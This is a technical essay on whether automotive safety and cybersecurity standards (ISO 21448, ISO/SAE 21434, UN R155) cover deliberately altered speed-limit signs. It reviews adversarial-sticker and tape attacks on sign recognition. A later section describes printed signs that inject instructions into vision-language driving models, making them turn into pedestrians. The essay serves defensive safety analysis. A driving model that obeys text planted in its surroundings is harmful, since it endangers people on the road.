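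In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked in 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was fully deployed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Both statements can be true, but a lack of citations is limited evidence because somebody has to record a violation before the police can act on it, and school buses run less in summer.

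Five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January, so a comparison with human drivers might well favour Waymo. But NHTSA is investigating the violations as a safety problem, even though none led to a collision. Its approach is closer to Koopman and Widen's idea of a safety constraint than to a positive risk balance.

### Which approval rules require such an argument

Regulators in Europe and at the United Nations require manufacturers of automated cars to make a similar argument before sale, although the rules differ by type of system.

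| Rule | Systems covered | What the manufacturer must show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Level 3 lane keeping | Freedom from unreasonable risk, to assessors competent in ISO 21448 | In force since 2021 |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Level 2 assistance with steering and speed | A documented safety analysis, and monitoring in use | In force since 2024 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Level 4 vehicles | Freedom from unreasonable risk | In force since 2022 |
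| Planned UN regulation on automated driving systems | Level 3 and above | A safety case and a safety management system | The UN timetable set the vote for June 2026, with legal force from about January 2027 at the earliest |

A Level 1 car that adjusts only its speed to the signs it recognises falls outside all four rules, even though it can speed past the workers just as a Level 2 car can.

National law can refer to the standard more directly. Putze and colleagues report that Germany's ordinance on autonomous vehicles requires a safety assessment that reflects the state of the art, and that it accepts compliance with ISO 21448 as meeting this requirement. Mercedes-Benz obtained approval for its Level 3 Drive Pilot on German roads in 2022 and says the system meets Regulation No. 157.

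Under the UN and EU rules, a national approval authority checks the manufacturer's case, usually with the help of a testing organisation it has designated. These assessors can see evidence that isn't public. The United States has no equivalent federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards, as it did with Waymo. Cybersecurity has its own approval rule, UN Regulation No. 155.

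## Where the standard stops at deliberate manipulation

Suppose someone deliberately closes the gap in the 6 with black tape. The camera outputs 80, as it did when dirt closed the gap, and the car speeds past the same workers. Whether ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to address the tape depends on a few phrases in different parts of the standard, and those phrases are not entirely consistent.

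### What the text excludes

Clause 1, which sets the scope, excludes "cybersecurity threats", a term not in the standard's list of definitions. It also excludes feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

The definition of misuse also excludes deliberate alteration of the system and use intended to cause harm. The second exclusion is fairly new. The British edition of the earlier specification, BSI's *PD ISO/PAS 21448:2019* (2019), excludes only deliberate alterations.

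The introduction to the 2022 edition also lists which standards cover which possible causes of hazardous events. Four of these causes come from outside the car's own systems.

| External cause | Where ISO assigns it |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable misuse by the user or by other road participants | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Active infrastructure, communication between vehicles, external systems | ISO 21448 and others |
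| The vehicle's surroundings, such as other users, passive infrastructure and weather | ISO 21448 and others |

A printed traffic sign is passive infrastructure because it transmits nothing, and ISO lists traffic signs among the elements of a driving scene. Someone who puts tape on a sign doesn't touch the car or its network. By ISO's list, the tape is part of the car's surroundings, so ISO 21448 covers it. But if the tape also counts as a cybersecurity threat, Clause 1 excludes it.

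### The case that an altered sign is out of scope

ISO seems to have chosen the broad phrase "cybersecurity threats" late. The Danish standards body DS lists a scope for the final draft that excluded only attacks exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities, the same wording as in the list of causes. The published standard uses the broader phrase in Clause 1 but keeps the narrower one in the list. If ISO made the change on purpose, it presumably wanted to exclude some threats that don't involve breaking into the car, and a sign altered to deceive the car is an obvious candidate. Clause 1 should prevail where it conflicts with the list, because it sets the limits of the standard, while ISO presents the list as an illustration.

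An attacker can also attack a car without touching it, by altering a sign that its camera reads. ISO/SAE 21434 covers a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their components and interfaces (ISO/SAE, 2021). The camera is one of those components, and the light from the sign is its input. On this view, a classifier that can be fooled by a strip of tape on a sign has a vulnerability, much like a radio that accepts forged messages.

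The definition of misuse also gives some support for excluding deliberate manipulation. It leaves out a driver who uses the car to hurt someone, so it would be odd for the standard to cover a stranger who manipulates a sign for the same purpose.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, written before ISO published the full standard, interprets SOTIF as explicitly excluding antagonistic attacks and therefore leaves security out of its safety case. An engineering firm's guide, *Differences and synergies between functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity*, describes ISO/SAE 21434 as covering the risks of unauthorised actions, including those of active adversaries. Taping over a road sign is also unauthorised, but in the sense that the road's operator has not permitted it.

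### The case that it is in scope

ISO's definition of a triggering condition does not specify how the condition arose, so it covers both dirt on a sign and tape across the gap in a 6. Fraunhofer's *What happens when AI gets confused* (2021) describes a sticker on a give-way sign, graffiti on a speed limit sign and overhanging branches as completely normal sights on the road.

The exclusion of feature abuse applies to people who use the system. The draft that DS lists gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. The 2019 specification similarly treats intentional alterations to the steering wheel as abuse. In both examples, somebody defeats a safeguard inside the car. A person who tapes over a sign isn't using the car's system, so it is hard to see how they could violate its intended use.

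Okada and Gallina make a similar distinction in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of External Human Interfaces*, their study of how driverless cars interact with pedestrians. They point out that misuse means use of the system, whereas people outside the car use only the road. They consider this a gap in the standard, because Clause 7 doesn't ask developers to look for triggering conditions in the behaviour of people outside the car.

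If Okada and Gallina are right, the person who taped the sign is not misusing anything, so the exclusion of intentional harm from the definition of misuse doesn't apply. The 2022 edition complicates this because it added misuse by "other road participants" to its list of causes, and a prankster on foot might count as one. But under either interpretation, the definition doesn't exclude a prank that was not intended to cause harm.

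The 2019 specification contains an example that resembles an altered sign. Some roads have a picture on the surface of a child running into the road, meant to make drivers slow down. The artist designed it to fool human eyes, but it can also make a car's camera detect a child who isn't there. The specification treats this as a limitation of the car and suggests analysing how the image shifts as the car moves, or checking with radar, so that the car doesn't brake unnecessarily. It also suggests altered image patches as test inputs and includes intentional traffic violations among the prompts for finding misuse.

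So the 2019 text did not exclude a case just because it involved deliberate human action. The comparison is limited, because the artist wanted drivers to be more careful and the same document states that it does not address security.

Some researchers also apply SOTIF to hostile acts. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) bases its method on the SOTIF process because studying how a car handles a compromised sensor is much like studying how it handles a weak one. It adds that ISO/SAE 21434 focuses on managing security risk during development and leaves specific attacks out of scope. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) covers inputs designed to make a neural network err. It acknowledges that this research usually counts as cybersecurity, but argues that developers can't overlook malicious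 traffic signs because they are part of the environment self-driving cars operate in.

The argument for including graffiti, theft and most pranks in the standard's scope is stronger than the argument for including a sticker designed to fool a classifier. Calling an ordinary vandal a cybersecurity threat takes the phrase far beyond its ordinary meaning, which fits the sticker much better.

### What each reading requires of a manufacturer

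If altered signs are out of scope, the developers can leave the tape off their list of triggering conditions, give it no share of the acceptable risk and exclude taped signs from their tests. The security team then has to consider the tape in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) under ISO/SAE 21434, which rates an attack by its impact and feasibility.

If altered signs are in scope, the developers have to treat the tape the same way as the dirt. They estimate how often cars meet such signs, test the classifier on them, and show that the car stays within its limit when misreadings from tape and dirt are counted together. After the cars are sold, the developers also check data from customers' cars for altered signs.

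Excluding deliberately altered signs creates a practical problem during road tests. Suppose a test car speeds once in its 300,000 hours because of a black mark on a 60 sign, and a road crew cleans the sign before an engineer can inspect it. If the mark was dirt, the event counts, and under the Bayesian rule described earlier the required total rises to 474,000 hours. If it was tape, the team can disregard the event and finish on schedule. Nobody may be able to find out which it was, and the team has an incentive to conclude that it was tape because that would spare it another 174,000 hours of driving.

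Developers who include altered signs need to estimate how often such signs occur. Road authorities can count stolen and defaced signs, but they have no data on stickers that people might add later. The standard offers little help even with ordinary misuse. *Modeling and Validating Foreseeable Misuse in Safety of the Intended Functionality* finds that it lacks concrete guidance for validating misuse scenarios. Deliberate manipulation is harder to study than drivers' habits because it depends on what strangers plan to do.

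A manufacturer could also leave the tape out of both analyses and defend each omission from the text. Its SOTIF team could classify the tape as a cybersecurity threat and exclude it under Clause 1. Its security team could reply that the sign is not part of the vehicle and that nobody exploited a security vulnerability.

### Eight borderline cases

The assignments in the last column are interpretations, since ISO does not discuss most of these cases.

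| Case | Cause | Intent | Could the same image arise naturally? | Standard that plausibly applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow covers the sign | Weather | None | Yes | ISO 21448 |
| The print has faded | Age and sunlight | None | Yes | ISO 21448 |
| Graffiti covers a digit | A vandal with no thought of cars | Deliberate, but not meant to deceive | Roughly, since dirt can hide the same strokes | ISO 21448 |
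| The sign is missing | A thief | Deliberate, for scrap or a souvenir | Yes, after a storm or a collision | ISO 21448 |
| A 60 now looks like an 80 | A prankster with tape | To deceive drivers | Sometimes, if dirt falls in the right place | ISO 21448, though a strict reading of Clause 1 may exclude it |
| A sticker makes the classifier fail | Someone who designed it for that purpose | To deceive cars | Hardly ever | ISO/SAE 21434 for the attack, arguably ISO 21448 for the weakness |
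| A counterfeit 80 sign stands at the roadworks | Someone who made or moved it | To deceive drivers, cars or both | Yes, if a crew leaves an old sign behind | Disputed |
| Tape covers the car's camera | The driver | To disable a function | Yes, from ice or mud | Not ISO 21448; possibly ISO/SAE 21434 |

Unlike with the dirt, a classifier that outputs 80 after a neat prank has read the visible number correctly, and a careful driver might read it the same way, so more training pictures won't help. The weakness is the vehicle-level rule that lets the car speed up at roadworks because of a single sign. ISO 21448 covers such gaps in the specification, and a map check or a ban on automatic speed increases in roadworks would help here too.

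A counterfeit sign exposes the same weakness. It is a real object that the car reads correctly, but it has no authority, so the error is most like wrongly applying a genuine sign. Developers already have to consider a genuine 80 speed limit sign that a road crew forgot to remove, and a car that copes with that may well cope with a fake one.

The designed sticker is the only one of the eight without a close natural equivalent. Bell (2025), in *自動運転車の安全性の欠陥に光を当てる（米国）*, describes research at the University of California, Irvine, which showed that multicoloured stickers on stop and speed limit signs could cause sign recognition to miss real signs or detect signs that weren't there. These stickers are cheap and easy to make.

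Covering the camera is the clearest exclusion, because it is both feature abuse and a deliberate alteration of the system. Ordinary SOTIF work may still address much of the problem. ISO lists a sensor blocked by ice among its examples of conditions that require a response, and a car that detects ice over its lens will probably also detect tape.

### Whether intent matters if the pixels are the same

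The classifier receives only pixels, so if tape and dirt produce the same image, it outputs 80 both times and the car reaches the workers at the same speed. If causes are classified by their remedies, as they are when ISO separates insufficiencies from faults, the tape belongs in the same category as the dirt, because training on partly closed digits and checking the map would reduce the risk from both.

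The main reply is that intent changes how often and where the condition occurs. In the sum that Putze and colleagues use, intent changes the frequency of a given image and the chance that someone is in the way, but not the probability that the car speeds past that image.

An attacker can choose the site, whereas dirt settles on signs regardless of who is working behind them. In the earlier invented example, one in a hundred instances of speeding led to an accident. Suppose an attacker picks a bend at dusk where someone is in the way half the time and half the drivers fail to react. One in four instances of speeding then leads to an accident, so the same camera image is 25 times as dangerous.

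The frequency of manipulation can also change abruptly. An error-free road test puts an upper bound on the risk from next year's dirt, which will resemble this year's, but not on the risk from a sticker whose design someone publishes next month. Removing a natural cause of misreadings lowers the error rate lastingly, but attackers can adapt to a fix by looking for another weakness.

Designed patterns often differ from those that dirt makes. A black-and-white pattern of only 10 by 10 squares has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Someone with a computer can search them for one that fools the classifier, whereas dirt is very unlikely to form that particular pattern. Dirt could still form a different pattern that fools the classifier, since there may be many, but a good record on dirty signs is weak evidence of how the classifier will handle designed patterns.

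These arguments apply to different steps of the process. Intent does not affect whether the classifier has a weakness, and it makes little difference to many of the design changes in Clause 8. It matters a great deal for acceptance criteria and validation targets, because both depend on how often events occur.

But the point about frequency doesn't justify excluding every deliberate act. Vandals and thieves act on purpose, but enough of them act independently that a road authority can estimate a fairly steady rate, as it can for storm damage. Such estimates fail when someone chooses a sign for its effect on traffic. Excluding only those acts would suit the standard's methods better than excluding all deliberate changes, although developers would still have to guess the motive behind some of the marks they find.

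Dividing the work by cause also makes combinations of causes easy to miss. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested a perception system on an altered stop sign, on an altered sign in severe sun glare, and on another in severe fog and low light. The system was too erratic for safe driving with the alteration alone, and it also failed in the glare. A subtler alteration might cause errors only when the sun is low. The SOTIF team would list low sun and the security team would list the alteration, but neither would necessarily test them together.

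### The second edition

Work on the second edition began on 14 October 2025 under ISO's working group on functional safety, according to *ISO/AWI 21448*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. This is an early stage, and national standards bodies have not yet voted on a full draft.

The posted scope repeats the 2022 exclusions word for word, including "cybersecurity threats" and feature abuse. This is weak evidence of what the committee will decide, because ISO posted the same text when it registered the project and may have copied it from the current edition. The posted scope also omits the list of causes and the definition of misuse. ISO could settle most of the borderline cases by changing only those, for example by stating whether passive infrastructure includes signs that people have altered.

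## How ISO/SAE 21434 assesses a manipulated sign

In a TARA of the taped 60 km/h sign, a security team combines the attack's impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5 and then decides what to do about the risk.

### Whether the sign belongs to the item

The team starts by defining the item, which is the set of components in the vehicle that together perform a function. For the roadworks car, these are the camera, the sign recognition software and the speed controller. The sign is not part of the item. The standard allows a team to consider systems outside the vehicle, such as the manufacturer's servers, but does not cover them. The team also describes the item's surroundings where they matter for security. It can therefore consider the sign without having to protect it.

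Published analyses set a similar boundary for the item. *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Ghosh, 2024), a dissertation sponsored by Ford, defines the item as software that classifies objects in camera images. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) uses a neural-network perception module whose tasks include sign recognition. Both items take the camera image as input, so objects on the road matter only through their effect on that image.

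Ghosh doubts that this approach suits automated cars, because most threat analysis methods come from office computing, whereas an automated car constantly interacts with its physical surroundings. An unsuitable method could give a false measure of how secure the car is.

The next step is to list the assets, meaning whatever is worth protecting, and identify whether an attacker could compromise their confidentiality, integrity or availability. The choice of assets can determine whether the tape counts as an attack. Ghosh lists seven assets, including the camera's vision, the raw image and the classification code. The tape leaves the integrity of the raw image intact, because the camera accurately records a sign that now shows an 80. But it compromises the integrity of the speed limit stored in the car, because that limit is no longer the legal one. A team that wants to cover altered signs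 should therefore list the stored limit as an asset.

### A risk value for the taped sign

The damage scenario is that the car passes the workers at 80 and hits one of them. The threat scenario adds that somebody caused this by altering the sign so that the car stores too high a limit. The attack path is the sequence of actions that leads there. Here the attacker only has to walk up to the sign, change it and leave.

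The team rates the safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts separately, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Ghosh equates a severe safety impact with S3 in ISO 26262, so the collision at 61 km/h counts as severe. This rating does not include controllability. A SOTIF team may decide that a dashboard display needs no acceptance criterion because the driver can ignore a wrong number. But if severity alone sets the impact, the display gets the same rating as a driverless car.

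To rate feasibility, Ghosh uses a method from an annex to the standard that gives points for five things an attacker needs: time, expertise, knowledge of the item, opportunity and equipment. More points mean a harder attack. A total of 0 to 13 makes the feasibility high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The risk value then follows from

R = 1 + I × F

where I is the impact (2 for severe) and F is the feasibility (2 for high, 1.5 for medium, 1 for low and 0 for very low).

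The table applies this to several attacks, all with severe impact. The last row uses Ghosh's points for malware in the classification software, and the points in the other rows are illustrative.

| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape on the digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High | 5 |
| Sticker copied from a published design within a week | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | High | 5 |
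| Sticker that an expert develops in a month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Sticker that takes an expert six months | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low | 1 |
| Malware in the classification software | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 18 | Medium | 4 |

Ghosh uses tape on a traffic sign as an example of a very easy attack. A layman can do it within a day, with public knowledge, unlimited opportunity and no special equipment. The feasibility would still be rated high if the workers' presence limited the attacker's opportunity and added 4 points.

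The ratings for the designed sticker are much less stable. Raising only the estimated time needed from one month to six lowers the risk from 4 to 1. Analysts who disagree about how hard it is to make a working sticker could therefore disagree about whether to act on the risk.

If a threat scenario has several attack paths, Ghosh rates it by the most feasible one. Tape and stickers both belong to the scenario "somebody alters the sign", so the rating is based on tape, and the difficulty of designing a sticker doesn't affect it. That makes sense for security, since an attacker has no reason to choose the harder method.

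Ghosh's table gives a sticker on the camera lens 4 points and high feasibility, but has no row for a sticker on a sign. Two of its ratings contradict the scale. A remote attack on the car's automatic control totals 15 points, which is medium, but the table lists it as high. Dazzling the lens from a distance totals 34, which is very low, but the table lists it as medium. That error raises the risk of injury from 1 to 4. Ghosh presents the values as examples for comparing methods, so they are poor evidence about real cars.

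### Treating the risk

Under the standard, the team can avoid a risk, reduce it, share it (for instance through insurance or a contract) or retain it. A manufacturer could avoid the risk from altered signs by not selling automatic speed control. To reduce it, the team could make the classifier more robust, use several sensors, compare each sign with a digital map or receive sign information by radio. Dede, Naydenov and colleagues suggest these countermeasures in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The first three countermeasures are close to what a SOTIF team would try against dirt.

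It is harder to say how far these measures lower the rating. With a map check, tape on a sign has no effect unless the map also shows too high a limit, though the tape is just as easy to apply. In an old 60 zone, an attacker would also have to falsify the map, which might take an expert months. At new roadworks, the map may already be wrong, so the attacker only has to pick the right place. If the team rates the easiest path, the feasibility stays high and the risk stays at 5, even though the map check protects the car at most other signs.

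A ban on automatic speed increases in roadworks would do more in this case, because it doesn't depend on the map.

ISO and SAE International have been preparing further guidance. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, describes a new concept, targeted attack feasibility, which is the rating developers want an attack to have after they add protection. A carmaker could use it to tell a camera supplier how much protection it expects. The guidance also develops cybersecurity assurance levels, which set how rigorous the engineering work must be based on the impact and the attack vector (the attacker's route to the target). A manipulated sign is hard to classify by attack vector because the attacker neither touches the car nor connects to it. In December 2025, Wooderson expected ISO and SAE to publish the document in early 2026, probably with targeted attack feasibility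 in a non-binding annex.

### Where published assessments disagree

No published assessment rates a taped speed limit sign through every step, but several rate something similar.

Pavlitska and colleagues consider an attacker who places a crafted object in front of a car of Level 3 or higher. They rate the attack's feasibility as medium, because the attacker needs physical access, and its risk as high. They give the same ratings to a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network see an empty road. Their analysis, which combines this TARA with a safety analysis under ISO 26262, has no row for signs, although sign recognition is part of the item.

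Pavlitska and colleagues treat the need for physical access as an obstacle, whereas Ghosh rates a sticker on the lens as highly feasible even though the attacker has to reach the car. For signs, Ghosh's view is more convincing, since anyone can walk up to most of them. Pavlitska and colleagues also rate the poisoning of training data with manipulated images as highly feasible because of "easy injection". That rating seems too high, since the attacker would first have to get the images into a manufacturer's data. They acknowledge that all their ratings are their own judgment, made without incident data or a panel of experts.

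In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) of the Joint Research Centre tested feasibility instead of estimating it. They tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published method for computing printed patterns that make a classifier misread signs. They used ten types of German sign and gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, the assumption most favourable to the attacker.

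The published code needed repairs, and the paper omitted some settings. The researchers wrote their own version, which came close to the original in simulation, fooling the classifier in 75.37% of simulated views of a sign compared with 77.53% for the original patterns. With a different set of simulated views, the rate fell to 54.97%. In a further test, changing only the perspective lowered the rate from 70% to 23%, and adding errors in placement, colour and lighting lowered it to between 7% and 18%.

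They then attached printed patterns to a real stop sign in a laboratory. The attack still worked fairly well when the lighting changed, but a small change in camera angle could determine whether it succeeded. Hamon and Junklewitz don't give a formal rating, but they conclude that such attacks are not easy on real roads without considerable resources and knowledge, and that this "would realistically lower any threat assessment".

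Their result lowers the feasibility of the designed sticker, but not necessarily that of altering a sign in other ways. They note that an attacker might achieve a similar effect by modifying a sign at random. A manufacturer that cited their study to dismiss altered signs would be rating only the difficult attack and ignoring simpler ones, such as putting tape on a sign.

| Assessment | What it considers | Result | Main reason |
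|---|---|---|---|
| Dede and colleagues | Altered signs or road markings | Medium to high impact, low risk of wider effects, no feasibility rating | Can cause deaths, but affects only cars that pass |
| Hamon and Junklewitz | A computed pattern on a sign | Lower threat than the literature suggests, no formal rating | Hard to reproduce, sensitive to camera angle |
| Ghosh | A sticker on the camera lens | High feasibility, risk of 5 for injuries | No expertise or special equipment needed |
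| Pavlitska and colleagues | A crafted object in the scene | Medium feasibility, high risk | Attacker needs physical access |

Grosse and Alahi (2024) reviewed more than 170 papers on attacks on automated cars in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*. They introduced qualitative measures of exposure and severity, and found a critical need for more realistic evaluations. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that this was not a complete TARA. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), from the University of California, Irvine, quantitatively assesses physical attacks on perception and argues that a technically successful attack may pose little risk in daily life if it is expensive, conspicuous or awkward to set up. Tape on a sign is cheap and quick to apply, though drivers or road crews may notice it.

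### Tests on commercial cars

Evidence from cars on sale is mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial classification system. Specially printed speed limit signs consistently fooled a car's perception system in real driving, although the researchers had no access to its internals. Dede and colleagues describe a case closer to the roadworks example, in which a small piece of black tape made Tesla cars read a 35 mph (56 km/h) sign as 85 mph (137 km/h).

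*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a larger study from Irvine, found that such attacks often fail. The researchers drove four car models at 5 mph (8 km/h) and tried to hide signs from them using published attack methods. Across 30 combinations, the success rate was 6.67%, or two in 30, and no attack on a speed limit sign succeeded.

One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign's location after a single detection, so an attacker has to prevent every detection during the approach. Suppose a sticker hides a sign in 95% of camera frames and the car records 50 frames on the way. If the frames were independent, the sticker would hide the sign in all 50 frames on only about 8% of approaches (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08).

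The same memory helps an attacker make the car detect a sign that isn't there. If the system detected a fake sign in only 5% of frames, the car would store it on 92% of approaches. Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, called faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected" in a UC Irvine announcement (2025).

The four models' results for speed limit signs don't fully support the announcement's claim that stickers on those signs can also confuse cars. But the study doesn't show that the roadworks car is safe. A sticker that hides a sign has to prevent the detector from finding it, whereas the tape changes the number on a sign that is still easy to detect. If the car stores the first number it reads, it would keep the false 80.

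The low test speed also affects the result. At 60 km/h, a car covers the same approach in about a seventh of the time and records about seven frames instead of 50, so in the invented example the sticker would hide the sign on 70% of approaches. The real difference would be smaller because neighbouring frames resemble each other, but a low success rate at 5 mph could still understate the danger at normal speeds.

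For a TARA, the study supports a lower feasibility rating for attacks that hide speed limit signs from those four models, but not for attacks that use tape or fake signs, or for attacks on other cars.

### Driving models that obey text on signs

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which process images and text together. Such a model may treat words on a sign as an instruction, even if the sign is not a traffic sign. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* (2026) describes how a team from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University tested this with a method called CHAI. The method uses a language model to search for effective wording, and then adjusts the sign's colour, lettering and position.

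The attack succeeded 81.8% of the time in tests with the driving model DriveLM. In one scene, the model normally braked for pedestrians, but when a sign with an instruction to turn left was present, it selected the turn even though people were crossing the road. Printed signs placed in front of a small robot vehicle succeeded more than 87% of the time. The model detected the obstacle ahead and the risk of a collision but still classified continuing as safe.

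The success rates depended strongly on the underlying model. According to heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs*, attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time across all scenarios against systems that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about half the time against systems that used the open model InternVL. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the physical tests were in university corridors, so these figures don't apply directly to a car on sale in late 2026.

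Models that obey text on signs change what a TARA has to cover. A conventional sign classifier can only output one of its known sign types, so the worst result of a misreading is the wrong limit or the wrong rule. An attacker could tell a model that obeys text to make any manoeuvre, and the damage scenarios would have to include turning into pedestrians. Optimised wording also works on scenes that were not used to optimise it, so an attacker could reuse it in many places. However, models often ignored unoptimised text signs, so the attack takes more expertise than putting tape on a sign.

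The researchers propose filters that check any text in the image before the system responds to it, training that stops models from treating arbitrary text as commands, and authentication of text-based instructions. A filter would have to let real signs through, including temporary ones with unusual wording, such as those at roadworks.

### Frequency and feasibility

A manufacturer might want one figure for the risk that its cars speed past road workers, whatever the cause. The SOTIF team can give it a rate, such as the invented limit of 10⁻⁵ instances of speeding per hour, and the security team can give it a risk value of 5. The manufacturer can't add the two, because one is a rate and the other is a rank on a scale without units.

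Converting feasibility into a probability would not work either, because feasibility describes how little an attacker needs, while the number of attacks also depends on how many people want to make one. Hamon and Junklewitz call the likelihood of attacks on signs hard to estimate and note that researchers still debate what attackers would gain from them. They add that the lack of meaningful measures and test data often rules out a quantitative analysis of cybersecurity risk. Ranking attacks by feasibility gives less information than an attack rate would, but it does not require a made-up figure.

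The two methods also combine causes differently. If dirt and glare each cause speeding five times in a million hours, the SOTIF team adds the rates and gets 10⁻⁵ per hour. If tape and a copied sticker both have high feasibility, the security team uses the highest rating, so the combined rating is also high. Fixing only the glare problem would therefore halve the SOTIF figure, but preventing only the sticker attack would leave the security rating unchanged because the tape would still work.

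An attacker also makes a second source less valuable. The earlier figure of one sign in 50,000 for a joint failure of camera and map came from multiplying their error rates, which assumes independent errors. Someone who tapes a sign at new roadworks causes the camera error on purpose and picks a place where the map is wrong too. If the tape works every time, both sources fail for every car that relies on them there.

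Repetition makes the difference larger. At the SOTIF limit, the earlier fleet of 100,000 cars would speed about once a day. If 100 of those cars pass the taped sign and speed before a road crew removes the tape, that one site has caused as many speeding events as the limit allows the whole fleet in about 100 days. The attacker can tape the sign again the next night or tape one somewhere else.

A TARA may not account for how many cars an attack affects. Ghosh's formula has no term for this, so tape at one site and malicious software sent to a whole fleet can receive the same severe rating. Dede and colleagues include scale by rating the "cascade effect" separately. They consider it low for an altered sign, which affects only the cars that pass it, and high for false software that an attacker distributes from a manufacturer's servers.

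### UN Regulation No. 155

UN Regulation No. 155, the approval rule for vehicle cybersecurity, requires a manufacturer to have a certified management system that covers development, production and the time after sale. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test whether the protection works. It must also monitor its vehicles for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. In the European Union, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The regulation does not require ISO/SAE 21434, but manufacturers commonly use the standard to show that they comply.

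An annex lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider, such as attacks on servers, communication channels and software updates, but it doesn't mention altered road signs. The closest entries concern false messages that a vehicle receives, for example by radio from other vehicles, and manipulation of the information that a sensor collects. The annex's example of such manipulation is a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. Tape on a sign also makes a sensor deliver misleading information, but it does so by changing the scene rather than disturbing the sensor.

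The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider any other relevant risk, so they can't dismiss signs just because the list omits them. The manufacturer and the approval authority must decide whether an altered sign is such a risk. A manufacturer that included only the car's electronics within the item's boundary might never consider whether it is.

*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (2023) criticizes the regulation for not considering aspects specific to AI. It proposes 50 technical requirements or best practices for systems based on neural networks and tries out three of them in an audit of a sign recognition system.

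### The 2021 European recommendations and later work

In 2021, Dede and colleagues made altered signs and road markings the first of their five attack scenarios. In their example, a sign recognition system trained on pictures of German signs read a "keep right" sign as "priority road" after a sticker-like change to a few pixels. They changed a digital image, so the experiment did not test whether the change would still cause the misreading once printed and captured by a real camera.

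The report's recommendations apply to AI in cars generally. Manufacturers should check the security of AI models and data throughout their life cycle, since an update can introduce a new weakness. They should extend their security rules to suppliers, consider security from the start of a design, and prepare for incidents specific to AI. The report also recommends mandatory standards for reporting such incidents, and more training, because developers often know too little about attacks on AI. For signs in particular, it notes that cars have no way to authenticate them.

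Later work has covered parts of this. Hamon and Junklewitz, who also worked on the 2021 report, followed it with their feasibility tests, and the Irvine researchers moved from isolated classifiers to complete cars. ISO/PAS 8800 now addresses the robustness of AI components and their re-evaluation after updates. UN Regulation No. 155 has made risk assessment and monitoring compulsory, but it has no requirements specific to AI.

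Testing remains the least settled part. Wooderson describes ISO/SAE 21434's requirements for verifying and validating security as "very high-level". ISO and SAE have been writing a technical report, ISO/SAE TR 8477, to explain them, but it will contain only guidance. Neither the standard nor the regulation specifies how many altered signs a car must read correctly before sale. A car also still has no way to check whether the 80 printed on a sign came from the road authority.

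## Proposals for analysing natural and deliberate misreading together

If dirt and tape can both make the same classifier misread a sign as 80, it seems wasteful for two teams to study them with methods whose results can't be added together. Researchers and a German government agency have proposed ways to join the two analyses. Some proposals include attacks in the search for triggering conditions, while others combine the analyses only in the final test.

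### Attacks as triggering conditions

*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, by engineers at Mitsubishi Electric and Japanese research institutions, adds attackers to an ordinary STPA. Its example is automatic emergency braking with radar, cameras and lidar. The analysts start without considering attackers. They write down five safety constraints, such as braking within a set time when an object is closer than a set distance. They then identify 21 unsafe commands and derive 15 hazard scenarios from them.

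Next, the engineers collected published attacks on the three sensors, sorted them into 11 types by the event each one causes, and linked the types to the hazard scenarios. This produced 102 attack scenarios.

Sorting attacks by the event they cause would suit traffic signs well, because the same event can have natural and deliberate causes. An analyst who has worked out what happens when the camera reports no sign doesn't need to repeat that work for a stolen sign.

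| What the camera reports | Natural or accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | A parked lorry hides it | A thief has taken it |
| 80 instead of 60 | Dirt closes the gap in the 6 | Tape closes the gap |
| A sign that doesn't exist | A lorry carries an "80" sticker | Someone projects an 80 sign onto a wall |
| A real sign that doesn't apply | A road crew forgets to remove an old 80 sign | Someone moves an 80 sign to the roadworks |

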